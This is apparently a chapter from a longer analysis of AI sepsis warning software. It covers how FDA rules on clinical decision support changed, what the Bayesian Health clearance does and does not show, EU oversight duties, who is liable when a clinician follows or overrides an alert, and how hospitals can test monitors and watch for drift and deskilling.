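The FDA's September 2022 guidance made time-critical software fail both tests. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of that guidance despite the year in its title, gives automation bias as the reason. The FDA argued that people are more likely to accept software's answer uncritically when it gives a single answer instead of a list, and that in an emergency they have too little time to consider other information. It also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which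 failed the recommendation test even in non-urgent cases.

The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected that Congress had not put time-critical decisions into the law, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. His objection is stronger against the test of whether software gives a recommendation, because urgent advice can still be a recommendation. It is weaker against the test of whether a doctor can review the basis for the advice, because the law requires this and a doctor with two minutes to act may be unable to do it.

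The January 2026 revision moved the FDA closer to this position.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-critical use and the recommendation test | Fails | No longer fails for this reason |
| Time-critical use and the independent-review test | Fails | Still fails |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Fails the recommendation test | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests |
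| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulated device | Regulated device |

The FDA published the revision on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. The agency explained that the first version still contained references to time-critical decisions that should have been removed (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency is still a factor in the independent-review test.

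The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. This is true for ward monitors, since software that alerts staff to sepsis, or to deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, was a device before the revision and remains one.

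The change matters more for programs that suggest diagnoses. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest several diagnoses, or a single one if the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as the software passes the independent-review test. The same language model could therefore go unregulated when a clinic doctor uses it for a patient with months of fatigue, but count as a device when an emergency doctor uses it for sudden chest pain. Similarly, the FDA will not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary data, but it will regulate one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

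The FDA states as fact that automation bias increases when action is urgent, but experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. A bigger weakness is that independent review mainly protects against wrong advice. When a monitor raises no warning, the nurse has no recommendation to review. However, the FDA advises developers of exempt software to show which input data are missing or unexpected, which would also help a nurse judge a low score based on old readings.

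### What the FDA cleared

On 30 April 2026, the FDA cleared a commercial version of TREWS, the sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Bayesian Health makes the product, which is officially called the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025, almost 14 months earlier.

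A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA considers a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA (2026) compared this device with Sepsis ImmunoScore, which differs from it in ways that matter for a backup.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Adults whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture | Adults in emergency or hospital care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
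| Timing | One prediction | Repeated predictions, within an hour of new data |
| Inputs | Up to 22 items | 115 items |
| Output | A score and one of four risk categories | A flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" |

The device predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within 24 hours, and staff must not use its flag as their only basis for a diagnosis. Bayesian Health has not validated it for children, maternity patients, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients not yet stabilised. A hospital that ran it for every bed would need to exclude these patients or test it on them first.

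### What the developer claims

On 12 May, Bayesian Health (2026) announced the product as the first cleared system to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA's comparison supports part of that claim, because ImmunoScore needs a blood culture order and this device does not. But clearance for use on patients not suspected of having sepsis doesn't show that the device usually flags sepsis before clinicians suspect it. Its 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, all of which a doctor who suspects sepsis may order. The model could therefore partly be following clinicians, as the first Epic model seems to have done. Bayesian Health could test this by measuring accuracy only up to the first order that suggests a clinician suspects sepsis.

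The company's performance figures come from research published in 2022 that covered 764,707 patient encounters, of which 17,538, or 2.3%, involved sepsis. The research reports a sensitivity of 82%, a lead time of 5.7 hours, and physician confirmation of one flag in three. At those rates, 1,000 patients would include 23 with sepsis. The device would flag 19 of them and raise about 38 false alarms, or two for each true one, compared with six at Tufts for Epic's revised model. The comparison somewhat favors the device, because seeing a flag may influence a physician to confirm it.

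Bayesian Health also says that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. This figure compares prompt responses with slow ones, so it cannot measure the effect of having the alerts. HealthDay (2026) made a stronger claim, reporting that the tool "has reduced deaths by nearly 20%" and that the FDA had "approved" it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* was more careful, attributing the claim about early detection to the company and explaining that clearance means a device is equivalent to one already on the market.

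Bayesian Health says continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight, but the FDA began listing sepsis alarms as devices in 2022. If the company is right, hospitals spent years using software that the agency considered a device but had not reviewed.

### How Medicare could encourage adoption

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, usually pays a hospital a fixed amount for each admission, based on the diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that buys a monitor therefore pays for it itself. Medicare can make a temporary add-on payment for some new technologies, generally covering up to 65% of their cost when the admission costs more than the fixed amount. In May, Bayesian Health expected approval for such payments from October 2026.

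The FDA had given the device Breakthrough status, which speeds up the review of promising products for serious conditions. Medicare doesn't require products with that status to show a substantial clinical improvement before it makes add-on payments, so approving the payments would not mean that Medicare had found that the device reduced deaths.

The payment would also subsidise the software, but not necessarily the staff who respond to its warnings. Suppose a monitor costs a hospital $100 per eligible admission and Medicare returns $65. The hospital now pays $35, but an extra night nurse to answer the warnings costs as much as before. Hospitals could reasonably use the savings to hire that nurse, but the payment would not require them to.

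### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it in any particular situation. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

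Under Article 26, hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A hospital that made nurses treat every flagged patient, with no right of appeal, would struggle to meet the oversight requirement. But it could comply by giving that authority to a doctor, so the Act doesn't guarantee that the nurse at the bedside can override the software.

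An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Even once they apply, awareness of automation bias may not help much. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, and planted errors still misled them. Article 14 would protect patients better if regulators read it as requiring evidence that clinicians can spot the system's mistakes.

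### Four cases of liability

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a patient generally has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same situation. The next table applies this standard to a sepsis warning.

| | The warning is right | The warning is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
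| Clinician follows it | The patient gets treatment. A claim is unlikely unless the response was slow or careless. | The patient may suffer from needless treatment. The question is whether a reasonable clinician would have noticed the mistake. |
| Clinician overrides it | The patient goes untreated. The record shows that the clinician had a warning, which helps the patient's case. | The patient avoids needless treatment and has no injury to sue over. |

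The risk of a lawsuit adds to the pressure on nurses to comply with warnings. But complying can also lead to a claim, as it might have if Adam Hart had given intravenous fluids to the woman on dialysis. Having followed the software's warning would be a poor defence for a clinician who could see the catheter.

A clinician who disagrees with the AI can protect herself, and probably the patient, by examining the patient and recording her reasons. A note such as "Breathing 16, lactate normal, will recheck at 04:00" shows that she used her judgement, which a click on "dismiss" does not.

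The table leaves out cases where the monitor gave no warning. The lack of a warning would not excuse a nurse who failed to notice that a patient was getting worse if a reasonable nurse would have noticed. Her lawyer could argue that the hospital had told staff to rely on the monitor, which might shift some but not all of the blame to the hospital.

### Who else can be sued

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so a patient harmed by a nurse's negligence can sue the hospital. The hospital itself can also be negligent. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after a cast cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because a jury could find that it had too few trained nurses to recognise the danger. The court also let the jury consider the hospital's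 bylaws. By the same reasoning, a hospital that sets a threshold for an AI's warnings without testing it, or sends the warnings to a nurse who has no time to answer them, could be liable even if the nurse did her best.

Patients can also sue the developer, but they must usually show that a defect in the product caused the injury. That is difficult when the model is proprietary and a clinician made the final decision. FDA clearance gives the developer only limited protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims against a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which Bayesian Health also used. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked many such claims against devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process.

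Courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so lawyers reason from cases about older software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, allegedly because a confusing ordering screen had led to gaps in the monitoring of his oxygen level. A lower court dismissed the claim against the software company, but a federal appeals court revived it. The decision shows that a software company can face trial over a design that misleads clinicians. It does not settle how a court would treat a model that gives a clear but mistaken low score.

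### What mock jurors think

Experiments suggest how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not similarly improve participants' judgments of the doctor.

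In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with 73% when AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI.

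Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms lowered the 73% to about 49%. This matters for sepsis monitors because most of their warnings are false. A jury might judge a nurse who dismissed a warning less harshly if it knew that six of every seven warnings were wrong. A hospital that measures its own false alarms would have that evidence ready.

These participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often patients would win. The direction of the effect is more believable, because a warning in the record makes a missed diagnosis look avoidable.

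### Could a monitor become the standard of care?

Suchi Saria, who founded Bayesian Health and leads the Johns Hopkins laboratory where TREWS began, said in a university news release quoted by HealthDay that the clearance "shifts what the standard of care can be". Clearance alone can't do that, because it lets a company sell a device without requiring any hospital to buy it. But if most hospitals used such monitors, a patient's lawyer could ask why one hospital didn't.

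A court might hold a hospital liable for not using AI as a diagnostic backup even if most hospitals don't use it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. American courts usually give more weight to customary practice in medicine, so this argument would be harder to win against a hospital.

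It would also be harder because a monitor's benefit depends heavily on how staff respond, which makes a monitor a less obvious precaution than a radio. The 731 hospitals using Epic's revised sepsis model are only about one in eight American hospitals. Even wide adoption, which the first Epic model also achieved, would be evidence of strong sales rather than of lives saved.

A duty to have some reliable way of spotting deterioration is more plausible than a duty to have a particular product. The randomised results of CONCERN and SCREEN support the broader duty, which a hospital could meet with a simple score and staff who respond to it. A premature legal duty to buy software could do harm, because hospitals might install a monitor mainly to defend themselves in court and never check whether it works.

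### Testing a monitor before anyone sees it

Many US hospitals that use predictive models don't test them on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their electronic record. Of those users, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at the data. Hospitals with higher profits were more likely to run local tests, so patients at poorer hospitals may be more exposed to models their hospital has not tested.

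The safest way to start is a silent trial, in which the software scores patients but staff don't see the results, so care doesn't change. The hospital can then compare each score with what happened to the patient and with what staff already knew at the time.

A hospital can estimate sensitivity this way fairly easily, but it needs far more patients to estimate c, the share of staff's misses that the software flags. Suppose a hospital runs a silent trial on 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have sepsis, and staff miss 30 of those cases. If the software flags 60% of the 300, the margin of error for sensitivity is about 6 percentage points. If it flags 40% of the 30, the margin for c is about 18 points, so c could be anywhere from 22% to 58%. Small hospitals would need to pool their results.

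Someone also has to decide which patients staff missed. Clinicians could read the charts without seeing the software's scores and note when a careful colleague would have suspected sepsis. Starting with patients who died, went unexpectedly to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest would save time but would leave out patients who recovered despite a delay.

The hospital should also read some charts of patients whom the software did not flag. If reviewers read 200 of these, chosen at random, and find no missed sepsis, the true rate of missed sepsis among unflagged patients could still be as high as 1.5%. With 860 unflagged patients in every 1,000, as at Tufts, that would be about 13 missed cases per 1,000 patients, as many as the Tufts researchers found.

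### Testing the response

A silent trial can't measure r, the share of warnings that someone acts on in time, because staff don't see the warnings. Once warnings go live, the hospital should record when each one appears, when someone opens it, when someone reaches the patient and when treatment starts. The average across all warnings can be higher than r for the patients whom staff would otherwise miss. Suppose staff act in time on 70% of daytime warnings and 30% of night-time ones, and half of all warnings come at night. The average is 50%, but if 80% of the warnings for those patients come at night, r for them is only 38%.

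A hospital could introduce warnings one ward at a time, in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did in the SCREEN trial. This costs little more than launching in every ward at once and gives a much better comparison than deaths before and after such a launch.

### When the patients change

A model that passes its first test can become less accurate later, a problem called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and the model was raising too many false warnings.

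Other hospitals had the same problem. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the alerts may have been correct, because many of these patients were in danger and severe Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis. But staff already knew that these patients were seriously ill, so more alerts would have added little.

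Michigan's staff noticed the problem because alerts increased. A fall in alerts is easier to overlook. For example, if a laboratory changed the code for a lactate test, the software might stop receiving the results and miss patients it would otherwise have flagged. A hospital should therefore investigate an unexplained drop in alerts as promptly as a rise, and check weekly that every type of input is still arriving.

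### Measuring what staff do without help

Michigan could switch off the alerts because staff could still find sepsis themselves. Any hospital that depends on a monitor needs to know whether its staff can still do the same without it, but this is hard to measure once the warnings are in use.

A harmful decline might also be too small for one hospital to detect. In the earlier sepsis example, the backup's benefit disappeared when staff's own miss rate rose from 10% to about 13.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a hospital would need about 1,570 sepsis patients before the launch and the same number afterwards. If 3% of admissions involve sepsis, that is roughly 52,000 admissions in each period, which would take most hospitals several years.

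A hospital can detect a drop in how often staff check patients long before it could count deaths from missed cases. Thirty patients each due two sets of vital signs a night should generate about 1,800 sets a month. If staff complete 95% of them before the software's launch and 90% after it, the drop would be clear within a month or two. It would not prove that anyone had missed a case, but managers could ask the night nurses about it. For heart tracings, doctors could record their own reading before seeing the software's, which would give the hospital an ongoing measure of their unaided accuracy.
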